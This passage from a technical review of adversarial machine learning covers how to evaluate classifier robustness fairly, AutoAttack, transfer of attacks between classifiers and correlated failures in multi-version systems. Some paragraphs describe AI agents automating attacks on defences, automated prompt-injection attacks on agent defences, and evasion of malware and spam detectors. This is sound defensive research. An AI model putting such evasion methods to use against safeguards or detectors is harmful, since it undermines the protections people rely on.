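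The last sign is less reliable for malware, where an attack can fail because the detector really does resist it. An attacker can turn any image into any other image, but someone who can only add content to a file may be unable to evade a detector that ignores everything they can add.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the re-evaluation of 13 defences mentioned earlier, describes another sign of a weak attack. An attack designed around a defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it, so similar results from the two suggest that the attack's designer hasn't found the right approach.

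### Why a tournament rewards the wrong classifier

Every evasion that a simulated attack misses raises the classifier's measured robust accuracy. For a classifier f, let R(f) be its true robust accuracy within the budget and Rₐ(f) the figure measured with attack a. Then

Rₐ(f) = R(f) + mₐ(f)

where mₐ(f) is the share of inputs on which an evasion exists but the attack missed it. This share can't be negative, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. When a designer compares f with another classifier g, the measured difference is

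Rₐ(f) − Rₐ(g) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [mₐ(f) − mₐ(g)]

A weak attack preserves the ranking of two classifiers if it misses the same share of evasions for both, but it can reverse the ranking if it misses more for one than for the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that f has a true robust accuracy of 20 percent and g of 45 percent. If the attack misses evasions on 40 percent of inputs for f but only 2 percent for g, the measured scores are 60 and 47 percent, and the designer deploys f, the less robust classifier.

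Seeking diversity makes this more likely, because the designer deliberately includes classifiers that work in different ways, and one attack is unlikely to suit them all equally well. Choosing the highest score also tends to select the candidate that the attack suits least, and each additional candidate increases the chance of this.

Simulated attacks give an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower limit. In 2020, one classifier of handwritten digits had a published robust accuracy of 96.38 percent. A stronger set of attacks lowered this to 93.96 percent, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32 percent, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. Such proofs exist only for certain classifiers. On harder image tasks at that time, classifiers with proofs were less robust in tests than those with adversarial training.

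### Several attacks instead of one

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the stronger set of attacks, AutoAttack, which combines four searches. Two follow the slope of a measure of error and adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores, making random changes and keeping those that bring the input closer to being misclassified. AutoAttack counts an input as evading the classifier if any of the four searches succeeds.

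The two slope-following searches measure error differently because the usual measure, cross-entropy, has the same weakness that spoiled the PDF attack. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but makes the network appear so certain that the computer may round the slope to zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a published model, where the usual attack was ineffective until they divided the outputs by a constant.

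Their second measure is immune to this kind of scaling. Let z be the outputs for the possible classes, y the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest outputs. The attack then tries to maximise

−(z_y − largest other output)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Multiplying every output by the same number changes the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the result stays the same.

Croce and Hein tested 25 published classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using attacks that could change each colour value by up to about 3 percent of its range. They report the results of each attack separately, so readers can see which classifier would have won if a defender had used only that attack.

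| Search used alone | Winner's robust accuracy, % | Same classifier under all four searches, % |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, usual measure of error | 89.48 | 0.00 |
| Slope, second measure | 59.54 | 59.53 |
| Smallest change | 60.12 | 59.53 |
| Random changes (Square Attack) | 71.43 | 0.26 |

With two of the four searches, a defender would have picked the most robust of the 25 classifiers. With either of the other two, the defender would have picked a classifier that the full set of searches evades almost every time. These attacks are not crude, since Croce and Hein chose Square Attack partly because it had outperformed other black-box attacks.

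The full set of attacks also changed the order of the published results. The classifier with the highest published score fell from 68.7 to 36.45 percent and dropped to 17th place. The runner-up fell from 66.9 to 26.93 percent and dropped to 22nd. The ninth-placed classifier lost only 0.27 points and rose to second. AutoAttack gave lower figures than the developers had published for 48 of the 49 classifiers without a random element that Croce and Hein tested, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test images, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

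AutoAttack has since become the standard test of RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking covers more than 120 models and lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against it. The second figure is needed because AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test rather than a final one.

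Even the same attack can give different results in different software. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine neural networks. They gave every attack the same number of queries and scored it by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved at each budget. The APGD attack, the basis of AutoAttack's two slope-following searches, scored 90.9 percent in one software library and 26 percent in another. They attribute such gaps to details like how often the search restarts and which measure of error it uses. A designer who takes the neural network attack from one library and the tree attack from another may therefore be comparing the libraries as much as the classifiers.

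### Feature lists and working files

A simulated attack can also be too powerful. The measured score is an upper bound only for the changes the simulation allows. If those include changes that no real attacker could make, the classifier may be harder to evade in practice than the test suggests.

The choice of simulated attack can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose two PDF detectors block any file unless its score is below 0, and each gives a malicious file a score of 3. The file contains one keyword for the script that carries out the attack. Detector A gives this keyword a weight of 4 and takes off 0.4 for every harmless keyword added. Detector B gives it a weight of 1.5 and takes off 0.8. If the simulated attack only adds harmless keywords, it needs eight to get past A and four to get past B, so A appears more resilient. If the attack only removes the script keyword, A's score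 falls to -1 and the file gets through, while B's score falls to 1.5 and the file is still blocked, so B appears more resilient.

| What the simulation allows | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing any keyword | 1 | 3 |
| Only adding keywords | 8 | 4 |

Classifier A is twice as hard to evade as B when the simulated attacker has to keep the script's keyword. This rule is realistic because removing the keyword means removing the script, and the file is then no longer an attack. If the simulation lets the attacker remove keywords, B is more resilient.

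It's much easier for a program to change the numbers in a malware detector's list of measurements than to produce a working file with those numbers. For the keyword counts in the PDF experiment, producing the file is simple. Biggio and colleagues explain that an attacker can raise one keyword's count by inserting comments, or another's by adding pages. But the counts can't all change independently, because one inserted object may add several keywords.

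Other measurements are harder to convert back into a file. Biggio and colleagues mention n-grams, which are counts of short sequences such as three bytes in a row. Changing one byte alters several overlapping sequences, so there may be no file that matches the measurements the attack arrived at. They suggest altering the actual file at every step and keeping the version whose measurements are closest to the search's target. The attacker then always has a real file, but the search is slower and may miss evasions that an unrestricted search would find.

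Rules that restrict the simulated attack too much make classifiers look more resilient than they are, which may be why the malware detectors in Simonetto and colleagues' tabular benchmark scored so well. Real attackers may also use changes that the simulation doesn't include, like the cropped and blurred images that evaded the commercial phishing detector.

A designer can check whether the simulation was too generous to the attacker by building real files from a sample of the altered inputs and seeing if they run. The simulation was too strict if a person can find working evasions by hand that it ruled out.

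### Letting AI systems run the attacks

Designing a separate attack for each candidate takes expert time, which is the main practical obstacle to a fair tournament. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this work AI agents built on large language models could do. It contains 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers, of which 51 came from the code of published research and 24 were simplified versions written as exercises for students.

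The agent gets the defence's code, an attack budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on unaltered images. They divided the task into four stages: get the classifier to run, make its gradient computable, try a single step along the gradient, and extend this to a multi-step attack.

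The best agent on the published code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run. It calculated a slope for 22, carried out the single-step attack on 13 and broke 11. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher figures. Together, the agents broke 37 percent of the published defences and 87 percent of the exercises. The newer Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the defences and 79 percent of the exercises.

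Using such an agent in a tournament could make the problem of uneven attacks worse. The agent never ran the classifier correctly for 20 of the 51 defences, and a designer who looked only at the final scores would count all 20 as robust. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. A classifier could therefore win because its code is out of date. The designer has to record how far the agent got with each candidate, and treat any candidate it couldn't run as untested.

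These agents used models from 2025, so their scores probably understate what is now possible. *Claudini* (2026) reports a more ambitious use of AI agents, in which they devised new methods of attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence.

Research on protecting AI agents from instructions hidden in the documents they read has the same problem as research on image classifiers. *AutoDojo* (2026) criticises the usual tests of agent defences for measuring resistance to a "frozen" attack, a fixed set of hand-written texts. It cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which stronger attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, succeeded against many published defences. *AutoDojo* also tested an automated attack on five defences that had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks on one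 model. The automated attack succeeded more often than the fixed ones against four of them. The fifth, Progent, still resisted it, so stronger attacks do not leave every defence equally vulnerable.

Automated attacks can also be weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, tried the *AutoDojo* attack on a newer model and found that it did little better than the original attacks. The paper leaves this result out of its robustness tests on the grounds that the attack put too little pressure on the defences, and notes that this may be specific to that attack and model. Reporting the result as evidence of robustness would have been misleading.

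### A fairer test

These findings suggest a protocol for comparing classifiers. Before testing, the designer chooses the test inputs, the changes an attacker may make, and the false alarm rate, and keeps all three the same for every classifier.

1. **Fit the attack to the algorithm.** A linear filter or a tree ensemble calls for an exact search where one is practical. For a neural network, the designer should use several slope-following attacks with different measures of error, and for a classifier with a random element, attacks that average over many draws. Every candidate should also face at least one attack that needs no slope. What should be equal is how thorough the search is, and that may require very different amounts of computing. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to stop improving. They argue that a classifier isn't more robust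 just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. An exception is an attacker who has to query a live service, where the number of queries is a real limit and belongs in the budget.

2. **Exchange the altered inputs.** The designer runs the inputs made to fool each candidate against all the others. This costs little, since the inputs already exist. If inputs made for classifier B evade classifier A more often than A's own attack does, then A's own attack is faulty and needs more work. This check would have raised the alarm about thermometer encoding.

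3. **Take the worst result for each input.** Suppose two attacks each evade a classifier on 40 percent of inputs, and never on the same ones. Reported separately, both give a robust accuracy of 60 percent, but an attacker who can use either will succeed on 80 percent of inputs, so the right figure is 20 percent. The gap is usually smaller in practice. For one randomised defence, the best single attack of Croce and Hein left an accuracy of 48.81 percent, and the combination left 45.56.

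4. **Look for signs of gradient masking before ranking anything.** The designer goes through the warning signs for every candidate, and most carefully for the one in the lead, because a high score is also what a failed attack produces. A candidate that shows any of them goes back to the first step.

5. **Hold some attacks back until the choice is made.** Designers adjust their classifiers to the attacks they test with, sometimes by training on them. The thermometer classifier had trained against the same weak attack that its developers then used to measure it. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, to the test data that a developer keeps apart from the training data. Ideally, someone who had no part in building the candidates designs this attack and runs it on both the winner and the runner-up. If the runner-up now does better, the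 designer can switch, but the held-back attack has then become part of the selection, and a fresh one is needed to estimate how robust the new choice is.

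## Measurements of whether an attack on one algorithm fools another

Testing each candidate classifier on inputs altered to fool the others helps a designer find faulty attacks and measure transfer, which is how often an attack on one classifier also fools another. If inputs made to fool one classifier usually fool a second, the second adds little protection against an attacker who has beaten the first.

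### How to read a transfer table

To measure transfer, researchers train several classifiers for the same task, attack each one, and submit the altered inputs to all the others. The classifier they attack is the source, and the one that receives the altered inputs is the target. The results go into a table with a row for each source i and a column for each target j, where

T(i, j) = share of the inputs altered to fool i that j also misclassifies

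The diagonal, where i = j, shows how well each attack works on the classifier it was built against. A row shows how useful a classifier is as a surrogate, and a column shows how easily attacks built against other classifiers fool a given classifier. Since these are different properties, T(i, j) usually differs from T(j, i).

The two linear filters from the earlier spam example show how the difference arises. Filter A puts most of its weight on one word, while filter B spreads its weight evenly over five. A spammer can evade A by obfuscating the one heavy word, but that isn't enough to evade B, which requires obfuscating any three of the five words. If the spammer picks the three at random, there is a 60 percent chance that they include A's heavy word, in which case the message evades A as well.

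| Attack | Evades A, % | Evades B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Made for A, stops as soon as it works (1 word) | 100 | 0 |
| Made for B, stops as soon as it works (3 words) | 60 | 100 |
| Made for A, uses a full budget of 3 words | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, the spammer obfuscates the heavy word and then two more. The message now gets past B too, so transfer from A to B rises from 0 to 100 percent, although neither filter has changed. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget and whether the attack stopped at its first success. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses attacks that use the whole budget, because inputs that the source misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool the target too.

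The number of classes also matters. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites work by Liu and colleagues on large image classifiers, in which altered images often fooled a second model but rarely made it give the particular wrong label that the attacker wanted. This difficulty does not protect a malware detector, which has only two labels, because any mistake on a malicious file means calling it benign, as the attacker wants.

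### Five algorithms on handwritten digits

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how often attacks on one handwritten-digit classifier fooled another. The classifiers were a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

The researchers first tested whether attacks transfer between classifiers that use the same algorithm. They split 50,000 training images into five separate sets and trained one classifier of each type on each set. Images altered to fool one logistic regression classifier fooled the others more than 94 percent of the time. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49 percent. Transfer was weaker between SVMs, between decision trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers.

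The tests of transfer between algorithms covered five classifiers, one of each type, all trained on the full 50,000 images, and an ensemble in which the five voted.

| Source | Target | Altered images misclassified, % |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43 |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42 |
| Logistic regression | Vote of all five | 44.14 |
| Least successful source | Neural network | 0.82 |

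The first row shows the highest reported rate between two different algorithms, and the last row shows the lowest. The decision tree was the easiest target, with error rates of 47.20 to 89.29 percent depending on the source. The neural network was the hardest, at 0.82 to 38.27 percent. The upper ends of these ranges may come from cases where the source and target are the same classifier.

The rows are not entirely comparable. Papernot and colleagues adjusted most of the attacks to change images by about 11.5 percent on average, but they couldn't do this for the attack on the tree, which changed images by only about 1 percent. Images made to fool the tree may have transferred poorly because they had hardly changed. The neural network results have a similar problem. Neural networks fooled each other more often than other algorithms fooled a neural network, but the experiment that tested neural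 networks against each other allowed larger changes and used smaller training sets.

The vote did much better than the SVM or the tree alone against images made to fool logistic regression. The neural network alone did better still, and no source's images fooled it more than 38.27 percent of the time. A defender facing only these images would therefore have done better to use the network alone than to let all five algorithms vote. That might not hold against an attacker who targeted the network directly.

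Papernot and colleagues then attacked classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's online machine-learning services, again on handwritten digits. They sent images to the services, trained surrogates on the returned labels, and altered new images to fool the surrogates. After 800 queries, images altered to fool a logistic regression surrogate also fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19 percent of the time and Google's 88.94 percent.

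These figures are weaker evidence of transfer between algorithms than they seem. Amazon's documentation revealed that its service also used logistic regression, so the attack on it involved only one algorithm. Google had not disclosed its method. Both classifiers misclassified about 8 percent of unaltered images, and the attack could change each pixel by up to 30 percent of its range. The experiment still shows that an attacker can achieve high transfer without knowing which algorithm the defender chose.

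### Three factors that affect transfer

Demontis and colleagues wanted to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. They assumed the attacker knew which features the target used and had a separate sample of similar data, but couldn't query the target.

Their explanation uses the loss, a measure of how wrong a classifier is about an input. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker moves the input a distance ε in the direction of ĝ. For small changes, the target's loss rises by approximately

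Δ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length is the first factor, and measures how strongly the target reacts to small changes in the input. The cosine is the second factor, called gradient alignment. When it is 1, the surrogate points the attacker in the best possible direction, and the transferred attack does as much damage as a white-box attack. When it is 0, the attack has no effect on the target to a first approximation.

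For a linear filter, the weights determine the gradient. The alignment between filters A and B is 0.65 whichever one the attacker uses as the surrogate, because it depends only on the angle between their gradients. But A's gradient is about one and a half times as long as B's. If the spammer could change word counts by small fractions, an attack prepared on B would lower A's score about one and a half times as much as an attack of the same size prepared on A would lower B's.

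The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss on a given input changes when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. Demontis and colleagues measure this as the variance of the loss over many such samples. If the variance is high, an attack on the surrogate may have exploited peculiarities that no other classifier shares, and it can fail even against the same algorithm trained on different data.

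Alignment can be compared across algorithms, but the other two factors can only be compared between classifiers trained with the same algorithm. If an SVM has longer gradients than a neural network, a designer can't conclude from this that the SVM is easier to evade.

Demontis and colleagues tested their explanation on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained a simple and a complex version of each of six learning algorithms, with stronger limits on how closely the simple version could fit the training data. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

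For every algorithm that could be attacked with gradients, the simple version was harder to evade in a white-box attack. The simple versions were also better surrogates on average. Attacks on them transferred about as well when the surrogates had only a fifth of their training data as when they had all of it. Alignment predicted which pairs would transfer well, and a designer can calculate it quickly without simulating an attack. Other researchers have used alignment to derive mathematical bounds on transfer and to train ensembles whose members share fewer weaknesses.

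Random forests have no useful gradients, but attacks on most of the other models transferred to them easily. Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find out why. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which was enough to change the result.

On Android malware, random forests were much more resistant. This experiment used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps, each described by yes-or-no features such as whether it asks for a certain permission. Demontis and colleagues kept 5,000 features, set the detectors to raise false alarms on 0.5 percent of legitimate apps, and attacked 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each. The other main findings from the digits also held.

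The random forest results differ because the attacks spread their changes differently. The attack on digits changes almost every pixel slightly, so it probably crosses a threshold on every path through a tree. The attack on apps changes only a few features, which are unlikely to affect all the trees.

### Recent measurements on malware and tabular data

*REPLICANT* (2026) trained an attack to learn a strategy for altering malware, then used the strategy on detectors the attack had not trained on. When the source and target detectors differed only in the period their training data came from, the attack succeeded 96.6 percent of the time, about as often as when they matched. When they differed only in their features, it succeeded 78.8 percent of the time.

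The paper also tested the altered files directly against the target, without running the strategy again. Across different features, only 42.5 percent got through. Most studies measure this second kind of transfer. The gap means that an attacker who can adapt their files to the new detector may succeed far more often than those studies suggest.

Transfer also depends on the choice of attack. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a single-step attack on malware detectors transferred better than multi-step attacks. The highest transfer score they measured was about 0.8. They explain that the longer attacks tend to overfit the surrogate, which fits the variability that Demontis and colleagues describe. A designer who measures transfer only with the strongest white-box attack may therefore underestimate it.

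Researchers sometimes use transfer in place of a direct attack. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests a random forest with inputs made to fool a neural network, because the forest has no gradient to follow. If few of these inputs fool the forest, it may be robust, or the network may be a poor surrogate. A direct search like the one Kantchelian and colleagues built for trees could show which explanation is right.

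*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a direct attack on random forests. The forest kept 48.3 percent accuracy under attack in detecting phishing addresses, far more than the neural network RLN. It kept only 11.0 percent in predicting survival in intensive care, far less than RLN. Whether an attack transfers depends partly on how vulnerable the target is, so a transfer table for one of these tasks is unlikely to hold for the other.

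Features calculated from the same raw input may not offer much protection. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) altered small photographs to fool a neural network, then tested them on an SVM, a decision tree and other simple classifiers whose only input was a summary of the directions of edges in each part of the image. The paper tried eight versions of this summary and concluded that it provides "no defense" against transfer from neural networks, even though it discards fine detail and so might be expected to filter out the attack.

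Transfer is also a risk for systems in use. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined a neural network that identifies file types for Gmail's malware scanner. Changing a few bytes of a file could make the network misclassify it, and files altered to fool other models could also fool this one. The researchers made the network 75 percent more robust, even against an attacker who trains extra models by exactly the same process. An error by this network can affect the whole scanner, so diverse detectors that rely on its output may still share a weakness.

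### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers tested a similar assumption decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, since two of them would then rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

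The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and all the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence implies that the chance of two or more failing on the same input is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), the chance that none fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. The measured failure rates give about 127 joint failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

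Programs from both universities failed together, so copying did not cause the joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line at an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs.

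Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the task too small. In their own study, they said, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that researchers in a NASA-led study of 20 programs, written with a method close to the one their critics recommended, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

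The reply also shows that voting helped. On average, a single version failed on 0.0007 of inputs, while three versions with a vote failed on 0.00004, about 17 times fewer. If failures had been independent, the same programs would have failed on about 0.000001 of inputs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence could overstate the method's reliability, not that the method was useless.

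Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Lyu, one of the original critics, still called the correlation between faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

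Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used agents from five vendors to write 69 programs in three languages from the original specification, and 48 passed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424.

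These experiments used random inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs on which several classifiers fail. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on about one input in 800. Such rare failures matter little if inputs arrive at random, but they may be enough for an attacker. Defenders therefore have good reason to measure joint failures rather than assume that separately built classifiers have separate weaknesses.

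### Language models give the same wrong answers

Large language models show a similar pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

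Using different suppliers helped only a little. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic design about 8 points more often, after allowing for other characteristics. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. A defender who builds a pool from the best available models may therefore get less diversity than they would expect from the number of suppliers.

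Kim and colleagues measured ordinary mistakes rather than the effects of attacks. The same altered input may fool two models that rarely make the same mistake, and models that share many mistakes may still need different attacks.

### Which differences reduce transfer most

Different training data from a similar source seems to help least. Attacks built on surrogates trained on separate data transferred well in both digit experiments, and a different training period made almost no difference to the attack in *REPLICANT*. This may be because the weakness lies in the data. The 2020 survey of attacks in cybersecurity cites a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers learn patterns which predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. Different algorithms would then share the weakness, as in Hoffman's example of the wolves and the snow.

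Using a different algorithm can help a great deal or hardly at all. Papernot and colleagues measured transfer rates between algorithms ranging from under 1 percent to over 91 percent, depending on the pair, the direction and the attack. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also cites experiments in which attacks did not always transfer, even between classifiers that were easy to evade directly. A designer can't tell whether two algorithms share weaknesses just from knowing which algorithms they are.

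Using different features looks more promising for malware detectors. In the direct comparison, it lowered the attack's success by about 18 percentage points more than using different training periods did. The edge summaries suggest that different features help less when both sets come from the same raw input and the attacker can change all of it. Hoffman's suggestion of adding a sandbox would make the detectors differ more, because a sandbox examines what the program does, and an alteration that hides a file from a scanner need not change that. Even with different features, though, nearly four in five attacks in *REPLICANT* succeeded once the attacker could rerun the strategy on the new detector.

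## Theory: what selecting, voting or random choice can gain

A defender's gain from a pool of classifiers depends on the transfer rates between them and on whether the defender selects one classifier, combines their votes or picks one at random. Simple calculations show how large the gain can be under each policy and which assumptions it relies on.

### Selection: what the simulated winner gains

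Suppose a defender has k candidates, and their real robustness, meaning how well they would hold up against the attackers they'll meet in service, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The defender can't observe this before deployment. They see only the simulated scores, which have a correlation of r with real robustness. If they deploy the candidate with the highest simulated score, its real robustness exceeds that of the average candidate by an expected

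gain = r · s · eₖ

where eₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for k = 5. The winner's simulated score is on average eₖ standard deviations above the mean. Because the correlation is imperfect, only a fraction r of that lead carries over to real robustness, and multiplying by s converts it to percentage points.

The table shows the expected gain in points when s is 10.

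| Candidates | r = 0.9 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

Better simulated attacks help more than extra candidates. At r = 0.3, going from 5 candidates to 20 adds about 2 points, while raising r to 0.9 with the original five adds 7. These gains are averages, and with five candidates and r = 0.3, the winner is less robust than the average candidate more than a third of the time.

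The correlation can even be negative, in which case the defender would do better to pick a candidate at random. This can happen if the least robust candidates are the ones that mask their gradients, because the simulated attack then misses more evasions against them than against the others.

The formula depends on how much the candidates differ in robustness, but not on whether they fail on different inputs. The gain is measured against the average candidate, which may be poor. In the spam experiment of Biggio and colleagues, all eight filters scored zero once the spammer could change 50 words, so s was 0 and choosing among them could not have helped.

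### Why the winner's score is too high

A simulated attack misses some evasions, and these misses raise a classifier's score. Choosing the highest score therefore favours classifiers that the attack happened to be poorly suited to. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most.

If the missed share varies independently of real robustness, and roughly normally, the simulated scores have a standard deviation of s/r. The winner's simulated score is then an expected eₖ · s/r above the average score, but its real robustness is only r · s · eₖ above average. Selection therefore adds

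eₖ · s · (1/r − r)

to the overestimate, on top of the share that the attack misses for an average candidate. With five candidates and s = 10, this is 2.5 points at r = 0.9 and 12.4 points at r = 0.6.

Testing the winner again with the same attack won't reveal that its resilience was overestimated. A new attack that fails for different reasons removes the part of the overestimate caused by selection, but the result is still too high by whatever the new attack misses.

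### Voting: the gain if failures are independent

Suppose a defender runs three classifiers, and an attack evades each of them on 30 percent of malicious inputs, independently of the others. The attack evades exactly two classifiers on 3 · 0.3² · 0.7 = 18.9 percent of inputs and all three on 0.3³ = 2.7 percent. A majority vote therefore misses 21.6 percent, compared with 30 percent for one classifier. If the defender flags an input whenever at least one classifier flags it, only 2.7 percent gets through.

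That stricter rule raises more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless inputs, again independently, the rule flags 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. A majority vote wrongly flags only about 0.03 percent. For a fair comparison, the defender would have to adjust the thresholds until every option had the same false alarm rate, because a single classifier allowed to wrongly flag 3 percent of harmless inputs would also catch more attacks.

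*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) analyses majority voting among models from a Rashomon set, the set of all models about as accurate as the best one. Its first theorem assumes an odd number of models that fail independently on the altered inputs, each with a probability of at most p, where p is below one half. Under those conditions, adding voters lowers the vote's maximum failure rate. With p at 30 percent, five voters let through at most 16.3 percent of altered inputs and eleven at most 7.8 percent. If each model fails more than half the time, adding voters raises the failure rate. For example, an attack that evades each of three independent classifiers 60 percent of the time evades the majority vote 64.8 percent of the time.

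The paper justifies assuming independence by suggesting that the failures of sufficiently diverse models might be "largely independent events", and a second theorem allows weak correlations. Assuming independence is risky, however. Separate teams wrote the missile programs that Knight and Leveson tested, yet the programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

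### How shared weaknesses change the vote

The next table keeps the evasion rate of each classifier at 30 percent and changes only how their failures overlap.

| How the failures overlap | Evades the majority, % | Evades all three, % |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0 | 0 |
| Independently | 21.6 | 2.7 |
| All three share a weakness on 20% of inputs, the rest are independent | 23.4 | 20.2 |
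| Always on the same inputs | 30 | 30 |
| Always in pairs, each pair equally often | 45 | 0 |

The shared weakness in the third row barely affects the majority vote, but it makes the stricter rule let through more than seven times as many attacks. In the last row, a majority vote does worse than any of its members. Knowing how often an attack evades each classifier is therefore not enough to predict how well a vote will work.

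Even classifiers that fail independently offer little protection against an attacker who has copies of all three and can try many alterations before sending one. Suppose each new alteration has an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each classifier. To have a 90 percent chance of success, the attacker needs 7 tries against one classifier, 10 against a majority vote and 85 against a rule that flags an input if any classifier does. A program can run 85 tries in moments. A real attacker would need fewer, because they can start from an alteration that fools two of the classifiers and adjust it until it fools the third.

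Only one kind of diversity withstands such a search. If the attack budget allows no alteration that beats the vote, more tries won't help.

### Bounds on transfer between two networks

*TRS* (2021) proves limits on how often one alteration can fool two neural networks. It counts an attack as transferring if both networks classify the original input correctly but assign the altered version to the wrong class the attacker wanted.

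The bounds depend on two properties of the networks. One is gradient similarity, the cosine that Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. The upper bound uses its largest value over all inputs, S. The other is smoothness. A network is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, so a smaller β means a smoother network. The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

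Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on unaltered inputs, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either network has on such an input for the attacker's chosen class. A large ℓ means that neither network is close to making the mistake the attacker wants. The attack budget ε is a straight-line distance, and B is the maximum length of either gradient. The theorem applies only if both networks are β-smooth and ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

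If each average loss is 0.05, ℓ = 3, B = 10 and ε = 0.1 (all invented values), the bound on transfer is as follows.

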